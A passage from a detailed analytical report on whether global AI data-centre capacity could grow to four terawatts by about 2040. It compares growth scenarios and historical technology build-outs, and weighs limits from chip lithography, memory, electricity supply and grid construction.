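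If the cost of a gigawatt falls, capacity will grow faster than the money invested in it. Musk told Patel that the world would have to build many more chips and "make them much cheaper". If the value of the stock grows by 6.8 per cent a year, as in the transformative scenario, the cost of a gigawatt would have to fall by about 16 per cent a year, from $12.5 billion to $2.3 billion, for capacity to reach four terawatts in ten years. If the cost fell by only 5 per cent a year, capacity would grow by about 12 per cent a year and reach four terawatts around 2050.

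### When the model reaches four terawatts

Wachter and Wachter calculate that, at a constant cost and 6.8 per cent growth, capacity would reach four terawatts in 2081 in the moderate scenario, 2065 in the transformative scenario and 2051 in the singularity scenario. (They also say the transformative scenario would take 36 years, which counted from 2030 gives 2066.) A cost of $40 billion per gigawatt would delay each date by about 18 years.

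These dates are based on smooth growth, but capacity in the model moves in jumps. Each rare boom multiplies the desired stock by about 2.7, so the three scenarios share the same set of levels: 141, 380, 1,020, about 2,750 and about 7,400 gigawatts. Four terawatts falls between the last two. The singularity scenario needs two more booms to pass it, the transformative scenario three and the moderate scenario four.

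With a 4 per cent chance of a boom each year, reaching four terawatts usually takes much longer than the smooth calculation suggests. A few histories with many booms raise the average stock, so most histories fall below it. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their date is for the average path, not the typical one. The next table adds the median date, by which half of all histories would have passed four terawatts, and the chance of passing that level within ten years of 2030. Both are this reference's calculations and assume that companies build the extra capacity as soon as a boom arrives.

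| Scenario | Date at steady 6.8% growth | Further booms needed | Median date | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2081 | 4 | 2122 | 0.04% |
| Transformative | 2065 | 3 | 2097 | 0.6% |
| Singularity | 2051 | 2 | 2072 | 6% |

In the model, AI capacity has about a one in 17 chance of reaching four terawatts by 2040 if two booms have occurred by the end of 2030. This estimate depends on the 4 per cent figure, which is based on the stock market's dividend yield, so it shares all of that figure's weaknesses.

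### Constant launches do not produce constant growth

Musk described a launch rate that climbs to a ceiling, which places different demands on factories than growth at a constant percentage. The table compares three ways to build from the transformative scenario's 380 gigawatts, all with 25 per cent depreciation. In the "gradual" case, additions are 300 gigawatts in 2031, rise in equal steps to one terawatt in 2036 and then stay there, which is closer to what Musk described. All figures are this reference's calculations, in gigawatts.

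| Year | Steady 26.5% growth: additions | Stock at year-end | Constant additions | Stock at year-end | Gradual additions | Stock at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 196 | 481 | 1,000 | 1,285 | 300 | 585 |
| 2033 | 314 | 770 | 1,000 | 2,473 | 580 | 1,239 |
| 2035 | 502 | 1,233 | 1,000 | 3,141 | 860 | 2,097 |
| 2038 | 1,017 | 2,498 | 1,000 | 3,638 | 1,000 | 3,197 |
| 2040 | 1,629 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,796 | 1,000 | 3,548 |

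If a terawatt is added every year, the stock more than triples in the first year. Growth then falls to 53, 26 and 15 per cent in the next three years, and to below 2 per cent in the tenth. The stock ends the decade at about 3.8 terawatts, short of the target. Starting from 141 or 1,020 gigawatts also gives about 3.8 terawatts, because most of the original equipment has been retired by then.

Under steady growth, annual additions would start far smaller and end far larger. In 2040 the industry would have to install about 1.6 terawatts, well above Musk's limit for launches from Earth. From 2038 onwards, data centres on the ground or launches from the Moon would have to supply the excess. Once capacity reached four terawatts, maintaining it would take one terawatt a year. If growth stopped there, almost two-fifths of the factories that made the final year's equipment would be idle.

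The gradual schedule falls between the two and leaves the world with about 3.5 terawatts at the end of 2040. The stock grows by an average of 25 per cent a year, but growth exceeds that rate only in the first five years and falls to about 4 per cent by the tenth. An average of 25 per cent over a decade is therefore a weaker requirement than 25 per cent in every year. Wachter and Wachter call for "sustained" growth at that rate, but the flow from which they derive the target would make capacity grow quickly at first and then level off.

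Steady growth uses less equipment because the industry builds more of it near the end and has less to replace. It takes about 7 terawatts of gross additions over the ten years, compared with 7.9 for the gradual schedule and 10 for constant additions. Constant additions, however, provide much more working capacity in the early and middle 2030s.

### Which ten years

Wachter and Wachter link the ten-year deadline to Musk's "mid-2030s phrasing", but say only that one might read such a deadline into it. In his interview with Patel, Musk described the terawatt as a limit and gave no date. If annual additions kept rising from a few hundred gigawatts in 2031, the mid-2030s would be a natural guess for when they would reach one terawatt a year. Total capacity would need several more years to approach four terawatts.

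The 25 per cent figure also fits the mid-2030s poorly, because it allows ten years from the end of 2030. Reaching four terawatts by the end of 2035 would take five years of annual growth at 60 per cent in the transformative scenario, 95 per cent in the moderate scenario and 31 per cent in the singularity scenario.

Counting from an earlier date makes the model look much faster. From 2022 to 2032, its AI capital stock grows by an average of about 37 per cent a year in the singularity scenario, 24 per cent in the transformative and 12 per cent in the moderate. (These averages are this reference's own calculations, in dollars. They assume that companies have installed all the equipment they want by the end of 2030 and that the stock then grows by 6.8 per cent a year. Slower installation would lower them.)

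The starting stocks for 2030 are themselves forecasts. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 30 gigawatts, and Patel's figure in February 2026 was 20 to 25. From 30 gigawatts, reaching four terawatts by the end of 2035 takes growth of 63 per cent a year. Reaching it by the end of 2040 takes an average of 39 per cent a year for fifteen years in every scenario. A high stock in 2030 reduces the growth needed in the following decade only because more of the growth has already happened. To reach the transformative scenario's 380 gigawatts, capacity has to grow by 66 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. To reach the singularity scenario's 1,020 gigawatts, it has to double every year.

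## How fast AI capacity has grown so far, and what else has grown that fast

AI capacity grew by about 120 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. The world's AI data centres needed about 0.4 gigawatts of power in 2020, 4.3 in 2023 and 21 in 2025, according to figures collected in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Growth of 25 per cent a year from 2020 would bring capacity to only 3.7 gigawatts by 2030, so average growth over the decade will be faster than that unless most existing capacity is shut down. Reaching four terawatts by 2040 would require another decade of fast growth, starting from hundreds of gigawatts.

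The table gives the growth rates of the main hardware series. Most come from Epoch AI.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed by AI data centres worldwide | 2020–2025 | 2.2-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Largest data centre, by power | since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold |
| Largest data centre, by computing capacity | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
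| Computing power used to train leading language models | since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Operations per second per dollar of chips | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | long-run trend | 40% |
| Capital expenditure of the five largest builders | 2023–2026 (forecast) | 71% |

### Chips and gigawatts

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips in use, so Epoch AI estimates sales from manufacturers' revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. Most of its figures could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier. It estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, depending on how long installation takes.

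Growth has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI's trend for sales from 2022 to 2025 shows 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1. But that average includes 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024, growth has been 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Google's chips show no such lull. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments from Broadcom, which supplies them, at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

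In the same sales data, chips sold in the first three quarters of 2025 had 2.96 times the computing power of those sold in the same months of 2024, but only 2.05 times the rated power. (Both ratios are this reference's calculations and leave out Amazon's first-generation chips, which have no power rating in the database.) Adding up the rated power of all chips sold from 2022 to 2024 and applying Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 gives about 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 30 gigawatts, so capacity somewhat more than doubled in a year. ITU's figure of 21 gigawatts for 2025 is about midway between the two.

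Data centres as a whole have grown much more slowly, because most of them still do ordinary computing. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), their electricity use rose 17 per cent in 2025, while world electricity demand rose 3 per cent. The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects the power demand of all data centres to rise from 104 gigawatts in 2025 to 132 in 2026 and 290 in 2030, or 22 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. In the Wachters' transformative scenario, AI capacity alone reaches 380 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than Gartner expects for all data centres.

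### The largest sites and training runs

Single sites are easier to check than the world total, because Epoch AI can follow their construction through satellite images and building permits. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site at Papillion, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had the equivalent of 760,000. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months over that period. Measured by power, the largest site doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

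Construction plans imply a slower rise. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growth to that level from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026 would mean doubling about every eleven months. Companies may announce larger sites before January 2028, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which leaves little time to finish one by then.

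Record-size sites are also a poor guide to the world's stock of AI chips, because a company can set a record by concentrating its chips in one place without adding to the total.

Training runs have grown faster than either chips or sites. The computing power used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI puts the yearly rate between fourfold and sixfold. For notable AI models of every kind, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. This is the longest record of fast growth in AI, and people often cite it as evidence that exponential growth can continue for well over a decade. But it measures the size of individual projects, which were tiny in 2010, so a researcher could multiply the computing power of a training run many times by using more of the chips that already existed.

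### Better chips do not mean cheaper gigawatts

The average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Epoch AI estimated this by dividing the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and gives a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

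Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works out at close to 49 per cent a year. The longer comparison is a useful check because three years that end just after a new generation arrived could easily overstate the trend. Epoch AI has elsewhere used a historical rate of about 30 per cent. One reason for caution is that the data value Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin.

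Rahman (2024) estimated in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of the best chips available has improved by about 40 per cent a year. The sales data imply a similar gain for one recent year, with 45 per cent more operations per watt (2.96 divided by 2.05). The gains within Nvidia's range look smaller. The next table compares four Nvidia chips, using the prices, power ratings and computing power in Epoch AI's database. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

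| Chip | Price | Rated power | H100-equivalents per kilowatt | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 400 W | 0.8 | $30 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 700 W | 1.4 | $36 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 1,200 W | 2.1 | $31 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | $31 |

From the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, to the B200 in late 2024, 8-bit operations per watt rose by about 25 per cent a year. The B300 is slightly less efficient by this measure. The last column, cost per watt, matters more for the four-terawatt target. Nvidia's chips cost about $30 per watt in 2020 and cost about the same now. Each generation does more work but also uses more power, and its price rises almost in proportion to its power use.

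Chip progress has therefore contributed a great deal to growth in operations but almost nothing to growth in gigawatts per dollar. At $31 per watt of chip power, and with total site power at 2.5 times that of the chips, the chips alone cost about $12 billion per gigawatt of site power. The Wachters' figure of $12.5 billion would leave almost nothing for servers, buildings and power supply. These figures also show no sign of the steady fall in cost that would let capacity reach four terawatts while spending grew slowly.

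Google and Amazon pay far less for their own chips. According to the database, Google pays about $14 a watt for its TPUv7 and Amazon about $8 for its Trainium2. If the industry generally moved from Nvidia's chips to ones like these, a gigawatt could cost considerably less, but the saving would not repeat every year.

### Spending by the five largest builders

The five companies' capital expenditure began to climb only in 2024. The totals below come from Wachter and Wachter, who divide the companies' worldwide spending by US GDP.

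| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Change on the year before | – | −3% | +51% | +69% | +98% | +44% |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Amazon is the largest spender in every year, and its spending would rise from $64 billion to $285 billion. Oracle's would rise from $5 billion to $105 billion. The IEA puts the 2025 total slightly higher, at more than $400 billion, and expected it to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, which leads to a similar total.

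AI spending alone has grown faster than the total, since the early totals include a good deal of other spending. If half of the $150 billion in 2023 had nothing to do with AI and that half has stayed constant, AI spending will have grown ninefold by the end of 2026. That is more than a doubling every year, compared with growth of 71 per cent a year for the total.

The demand comes partly from AI developers that rent the equipment, and their bills were still rising quickly in autumn 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

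Wachter and Wachter compare the totals with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of US GDP. By their figures, AI investment easily passes that peak in 2026. But their ratio overstates investment within the United States, because some of the money goes to data centres in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only domestic investment and finds that data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, about level with the telecommunications peak and up from 0.7 per cent before the AI boom.

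### Growth that can happen only once

Higher spending and better performance per dollar explain most of the increase in new computing capacity. Spending rose by about 70 per cent a year and performance per dollar by 49 per cent, which together match the observed growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.70 × 1.49). Engineers can keep improving chips for some time, and companies can keep raising spending as long as revenue follows. Developers could reach the limits of other sources of recent growth within a few years.

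Developers have lengthened their largest training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A run longer than about nine months doesn't make sense, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. On current trends, leading developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and everything else continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

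OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together they had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. They could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year, even with better chips.

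Unlike either of these, switching existing data centres from ordinary computing to AI adds to the world's stock of AI capacity in gigawatts. Gartner expects AI servers to use more electricity than conventional ones from 2027. If AI took over every site in Gartner's 104-gigawatt total for 2025, its capacity would rise about 3.5-fold from 30 gigawatts without any new grid connections. That would cover less than six years of growth at 25 per cent a year, and much of the space is unavailable because ordinary websites, banks and offices still need their servers. Once AI had taken over all the sites, its capacity could not grow faster than data centres as a whole.

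The gains from smaller number formats are limited in a similar way. A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI notes that leading developers now widely use 8 bits for both training and inference. The number of bits can be halved only a few more times before the numbers carry too little information to be useful.

The companies have also been spending a larger share of their income on AI. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the five builders' capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow to spend more than they earn for a while, but the share of income they spend on AI cannot keep rising as it did between 2023 and 2026. Since a dollar buys no more gigawatts than before, growth in gigawatts must eventually match growth in the money available.

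### Technologies that grew by 25 per cent a year for a decade

Few physical technologies have kept up such a rate for ten years, and most of those began very small. The table shows an early decade of fast growth for five of them, and the next decade. The data come from the International Renewable Energy Agency for wind and solar, the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear power, US government statistics for railways and United Nations statistics for mobile phones. The amounts are rounded, and the growth rates are this reference's calculations.

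| Technology | Fast decade | Growth per year | Next decade | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | 1850–60: 9,000 to 30,600 miles | 13% | 1860–70: to 52,900 miles | 6% |
| Nuclear power | 1970–80: 16 to 135 GW | 24% | 1980–90: to 325 GW | 9% |
| Wind power | 2000–10: 17 to 181 GW | 27% | 2010–20: to 733 GW | 15% |
| Mobile-phone subscriptions | 1990–2000: 11 million to 740 million | 52% | 2000–10: to 5.3 billion | 22% |
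| Solar power | 2004–14: 4 to 180 GW | 46% | 2014–24: to 1,865 GW | 26% |

All five slowed down in the second decade, and only solar power stayed above 25 per cent. Railways are the usual comparison for AI because they took up so much of the economy, but the American network grew by only 7.5 per cent a year from 1850 to 1890, from 9,000 to 164,000 miles. It grew by about 60 per cent a year in the 1830s, but the country had only 23 miles of track at the start of that decade.

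Solar is by far the best precedent. More capacity was added in 2025 than in 2024, so shifting the ten-year period forward by a year makes little difference. Even solar did not grow by 25 per cent every year. Its growth slowed to just over 20 per cent around 2020, then rose above 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024.

How useful the precedent is depends on AI's starting capacity. Solar had about 40 gigawatts in 2010, a little more than AI had at the end of 2025, and grew by 33 per cent a year for the next ten years. Wind grew by about 24 per cent a year from 31 gigawatts in 2002. A decade of 25 per cent growth from AI's present size would be fast but not unprecedented. The Wachters' transformative scenario starts from 380 gigawatts, which solar reached around the end of 2017. Solar then grew by an average of 25 per cent a year over the next seven years, just short of the 26.5 per cent the scenario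 needs. To match the scenario over the full ten years, solar would have to reach four terawatts by the end of 2027, more than twice its 2024 level.

Two differences make the task harder for AI than for solar. First, a gigawatt of large solar plants cost about $0.7 billion in 2024, while estimates for a gigawatt of AI capacity range from $12.5 billion to $40 billion. Second, solar panels last 25 years or more, so nearly every new one adds to total capacity. If a quarter of the world's solar capacity had disappeared each year, as the Wachters assume for AI equipment, the same yearly additions would have brought it to only about one terawatt in 2024, and growth over the decade would have been 19 per cent a year instead of 26.

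Computing has at times grown much faster, though in operations rather than power. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year from 1986 to 2007 and its two-way telecommunications capacity by 28 per cent. Most of this growth came from better devices. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that the computing work done in data centres rose about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, or 26 per cent a year, while their electricity use rose by 6 per cent over the whole eight years.

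Growth of 25 per cent a year in computing capacity for a decade would be ordinary by historical standards. But if AI capacity measured in gigawatts grew that fast for a decade, starting from several hundred gigawatts, it would match or beat the fastest large expansion in the table.

### Why growth slows as a technology gets larger

A small industry can expand by drawing on larger ones. When solar panels were rare, their makers could use silicon left over from the electronics industry, and AI developers at first bought chips from factories that mostly served other customers. Once an industry is large, it has to build its own factories and train workers, and its suppliers have to do the same. Growth also slows as demand is met. Mobile phone growth slowed after 2000 partly because a growing share of the world's adults already had a phone.

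Kramer and Haigh (2009), in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy*, proposed a rule for how new energy sources grow. In the twentieth century, these sources grew about tenfold per decade, or 26 per cent a year, until they supplied around 1 per cent of the world's energy. After that they grew by a roughly constant amount each year, so their percentage growth fell. Solar reached about 1 per cent only around 2023, measured by the electricity it delivers, so there is little evidence yet on whether it will follow the rule.

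AI uses energy instead of supplying it, so the rule does not apply to it directly. But 380 gigawatts of AI capacity, running most of the time, would use a little over 1 per cent of the roughly 20 terawatts the world consumes on average. The decade of growth to four terawatts would therefore begin at about the size at which the older energy sources stopped growing exponentially.

Researchers have used such histories to check future scenarios. Wilson, Grubler, Bauer and colleagues (2013), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, fitted S-shaped curves to records of the total capacity ever installed for each technology. An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest halfway up and levels off at a ceiling. They measured the height of each curve's ceiling, adjusted for the size of the energy system, and the number of years capacity took to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of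 the ceiling. Technologies that grew more took longer to do so, and the relationship was fairly regular. They then checked whether the power plants in climate scenarios followed the same pattern.

The scenarios projected less growth than history would suggest for the time allowed. Wilson and his colleagues advised caution about this result because they had few data points. Solar's later growth supports it, however, and is a good reason not to assume that a scenario is too fast merely because its growth looks dramatic.

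The method is hard to use on AI because nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where the ceiling lies, but it can show what a given ceiling would imply. If AI capacity rose from 380 gigawatts to four terawatts in ten years and the ceiling were eight terawatts, growth would be 33 per cent in the first year and 17 per cent in the tenth. If the ceiling were only 4.4 terawatts, early growth would have to exceed 50 per cent a year. (Both cases are this reference's calculations.) If growth slows in the normal way, an average of 26.5 per cent therefore requires a faster start or a final level far above four terawatts.

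### Choosing only the successes

Every technology in the historical table became important, which is why good statistics exist for it. A fair test would start with all the technologies that were growing quickly at some early date and count how many kept growing quickly. That list would include concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid. Its capacity grew more than sixfold between 2008 and 2013, to about 4 gigawatts, but had reached only about 7 gigawatts by 2024. The choice of dates also biases the comparison towards fast growth, since anyone looking for fast decades will pick each technology's best ten years.

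The bias can also work in the other direction, because slow growth does not prove that faster growth was impossible. American railway companies might have laid track faster if more people had lived along the routes, and buyers of nuclear plants lost interest as costs rose and electricity demand slowed. If AI earned far more per gigawatt than these technologies did, companies would have a stronger reason to overcome the obstacles.

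An early growth trend can badly mislead even specialists, as it did with nuclear power. World nuclear capacity grew by more than 30 per cent a year in the 1960s. In the mid-1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast as much as about 4,000 gigawatts by 2000, but actual capacity that year was about 350 gigawatts.

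## Chips, electricity and building time as limits

If AI capacity grew by 25 per cent a year from 380 gigawatts, the level in the Wachters' transformative scenario for the end of 2030, it would reach about 3.5 terawatts in 2040. If a quarter of the stock retired each year, the industry would have to install 190 gigawatts in 2031 and about 1,420 in 2040. It added about 16 gigawatts in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures for chip sales. Annual installations would have to rise almost twelvefold by 2031, or about 50 per cent a year, and then another 7.5-fold by 2040.

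Chip factories would have to supply chips for all 190 gigawatts in 2031, but power companies would only have to cover the net increase of 95 gigawatts, because replacement chips can use existing electricity connections.

### From lithography machine to finished site

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print the circuit patterns of leading AI chips on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of these machines. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects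 demand to exceed supply in both years. He says in IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) that ASML is looking for ways to expand by more than 30 per cent in 2028.

Chip output will grow more slowly than ASML's sales. The machines last for many years, so output depends on how many are in use. Adding up ASML's annual results gives a little over 300 sold by the end of 2025. If it sells 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the number in use will grow by 20 to 23 per cent a year. If sales then stay at 110, there will be about 800 machines at the end of 2030, and growth will have slowed to 16 per cent.

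Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, roughly estimated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026 that making the processors and memory for one gigawatt of AI capacity keeps about 3.5 EUV machines busy for a year. By that ratio, AI used about a fifth of the world's machines in 2025. The 800 machines of 2030 could supply about 230 gigawatts a year if they made nothing else. Installing 190 gigawatts in 2031 would occupy five-sixths of them, leaving one-sixth for all the phones, laptops and ordinary servers that need advanced chips. Even reaching 380 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would take nearly half of all EUV machine time from 2026 onwards, not counting the time needed to replace retired chips.

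The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplies most of the wafers for AI processors. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) puts the company's capital expenditure for 2026 at $60 billion to $64 billion. Analysts expect between $75 billion and $90 billion for 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC has about 25 construction projects under way. Over the next few years it plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan, for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. It expects capacity for its newest chips, at 2 nanometres, to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). AI developers will have to share that capacity with phone makers.

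Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. A shortage developed over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, 2026). Memory manufacturers are responding by buying more equipment, and ASML's sales to them should rise by about 75 per cent in 2026.

Packaging, the next step, joins the processor and its memory on a common base. It is also in short supply, but it does not need EUV machines, so over a decade it should be easier to expand than processor or memory production.

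The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. A server rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power as 65 households. Such racks need new kinds of power electronics, some of which depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* uses satellite images to track 93 large AI data centres, whose capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. Their capacity should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). The agency counts 120 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds and expects another 120 by 2030, with three-quarters of the new capacity for AI. That would bring AI capacity to perhaps 130 to 150 gigawatts, close to the Wachters' moderate scenario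 and well short of 380 gigawatts.

The last column of the table converts each expansion into gigawatts of AI capacity per year. These figures are this report's own calculations, and the first two start from the 16 gigawatts added in 2025.

| Step | Present position | Announced or expected expansion | AI capacity it allows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 17 sold in a quarter | Output up 30% in 2027, and 30% or more in 2028 | About 30 GW by the end of 2028 at AI's 2025 share of machines; 165 GW if AI used them all |
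| Advanced wafers (TSMC) | Sales up 44% in 2026 | 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 | About 23 GW in 2026 if AI capacity grows in line with sales |
| Memory | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 | Purchases of ASML machines up 75% in 2026 | Less than the supply of processors would allow until 2028 |
| 93 large AI sites | 17 GW | 50 GW when complete | 11 to 17 GW, if completion takes two to three years |
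| All data centres | 120 GW | 120 GW more by 2030 | About 22 GW |

### Electricity

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* sets out four scenarios for the electricity use of all data centres up to 2035, starting from 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024.

| Case | Main assumption | Use in 2035 | Growth per year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer supply problems | Over 1,700 TWh | 14% |
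| Base | Current industry projections | 1,200 TWh | 10% |
| High Efficiency | Faster gains in hardware and software efficiency | 970 TWh | 8% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks | 700 TWh | 5% |

These cases date from April 2025, but the agency has changed its central projection very little since then. Its forecast for 2030 was 945 TWh in 2025, 950 TWh in the April 2026 update and 1,000 TWh in the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, points out that the only significant revision in April 2026 was a lower Lift-Off case for the next few years, because of physical limits on construction.

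None of the cases has growth near 25 per cent a year. In the Base Case, growth slows from about 15 per cent a year before 2030 to 5 per cent in the five years after. But these totals include ordinary computing, which grows more slowly than AI. Electricity use by AI servers alone rises by 30 per cent a year to 2030 in the Base Case. The agency also thinks growth could be higher after 2030, once investment has eased the shortages of chips and electrical equipment.

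A gigawatt of capacity running at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, or about half their capacity. At the same ratio, the transformative scenario's 380 gigawatts of AI capacity would use about 1,660 TWh in 2030. That is far more than the IEA expects all data centres to use that year, and nearly as much as they use in the Lift-Off case in 2035.

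Four terawatts of AI capacity running at full power would use 35,040 TWh a year, 8 per cent more than the 32,402 TWh the world generated in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). At half power it would use 54 per cent of the 2025 total. The IEA expects world generation to reach 43,964 TWh in 2035, an average of 5.0 terawatts, if governments carry out the policies they have announced.

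The yearly increases are a better test of feasibility, because they show how fast power companies would have to build. World electricity demand should grow by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026). If AI capacity grows by 25 per cent a year from 380 gigawatts and data centres run at half power, AI's demand would rise by about 420 TWh in 2031 and about 1,270 TWh in 2036. The 2036 increase alone would be larger than the current yearly growth in total world demand. At full power, AI's yearly increase would exceed 1,100 TWh in 2033.

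World generation would then have to grow by roughly 5 per cent a year through the 2030s instead of 3, or by about 7 per cent if AI ran at full power. China's generation grew by about 12 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010, so such rates are possible for a large country that prioritises building power stations, but world generation has not grown that fast in recent decades. At half power, AI would add about 13,800 TWh of demand from 2030 to 2040, twice the increase the IEA expects in world solar output between 2025 and 2035.

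More efficient chips may not reduce electricity demand. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025. Users have moved to video, reasoning and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI sector to a large model of energy and the economy to study the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on AI electricity use in the United States up to 2050. With efficiency held constant, American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, growth of only 3.5 per cent a year. Changing how strongly users respond to prices alters electricity use by less than 5 per cent, while a stronger response to rising incomes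 can raise it by about 150 per cent by mid-century. Growth is slow largely because the model ties demand for AI to national income. A model of this kind cannot estimate how fast power companies could build if AI developers were willing to pay.

Power stations are quicker to build than the lines that connect them. Renewable plants take one to five years, about as long as some very large data centres, while transmission projects can take three to five times longer. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grid can now supply at its peak, though the IEA does not expect all of them to be built.

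Many American developers plan to avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, put the on-site projects in the United States at 47 gigawatts in June. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that two months later the IEA counted about 180 gigawatts of planned gas plants linked to American data centres, though that total may include plants located elsewhere. The agency expects data centres to have only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. A site without a grid connection also needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand, to allow for breakdowns and sudden swings in load, so those plants would support perhaps 9 to 21 gigawatts of data centres. Turbines are also scarce, and orders for them rose 70 per cent in 2025.

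### Lead times and the case for growth to 2030

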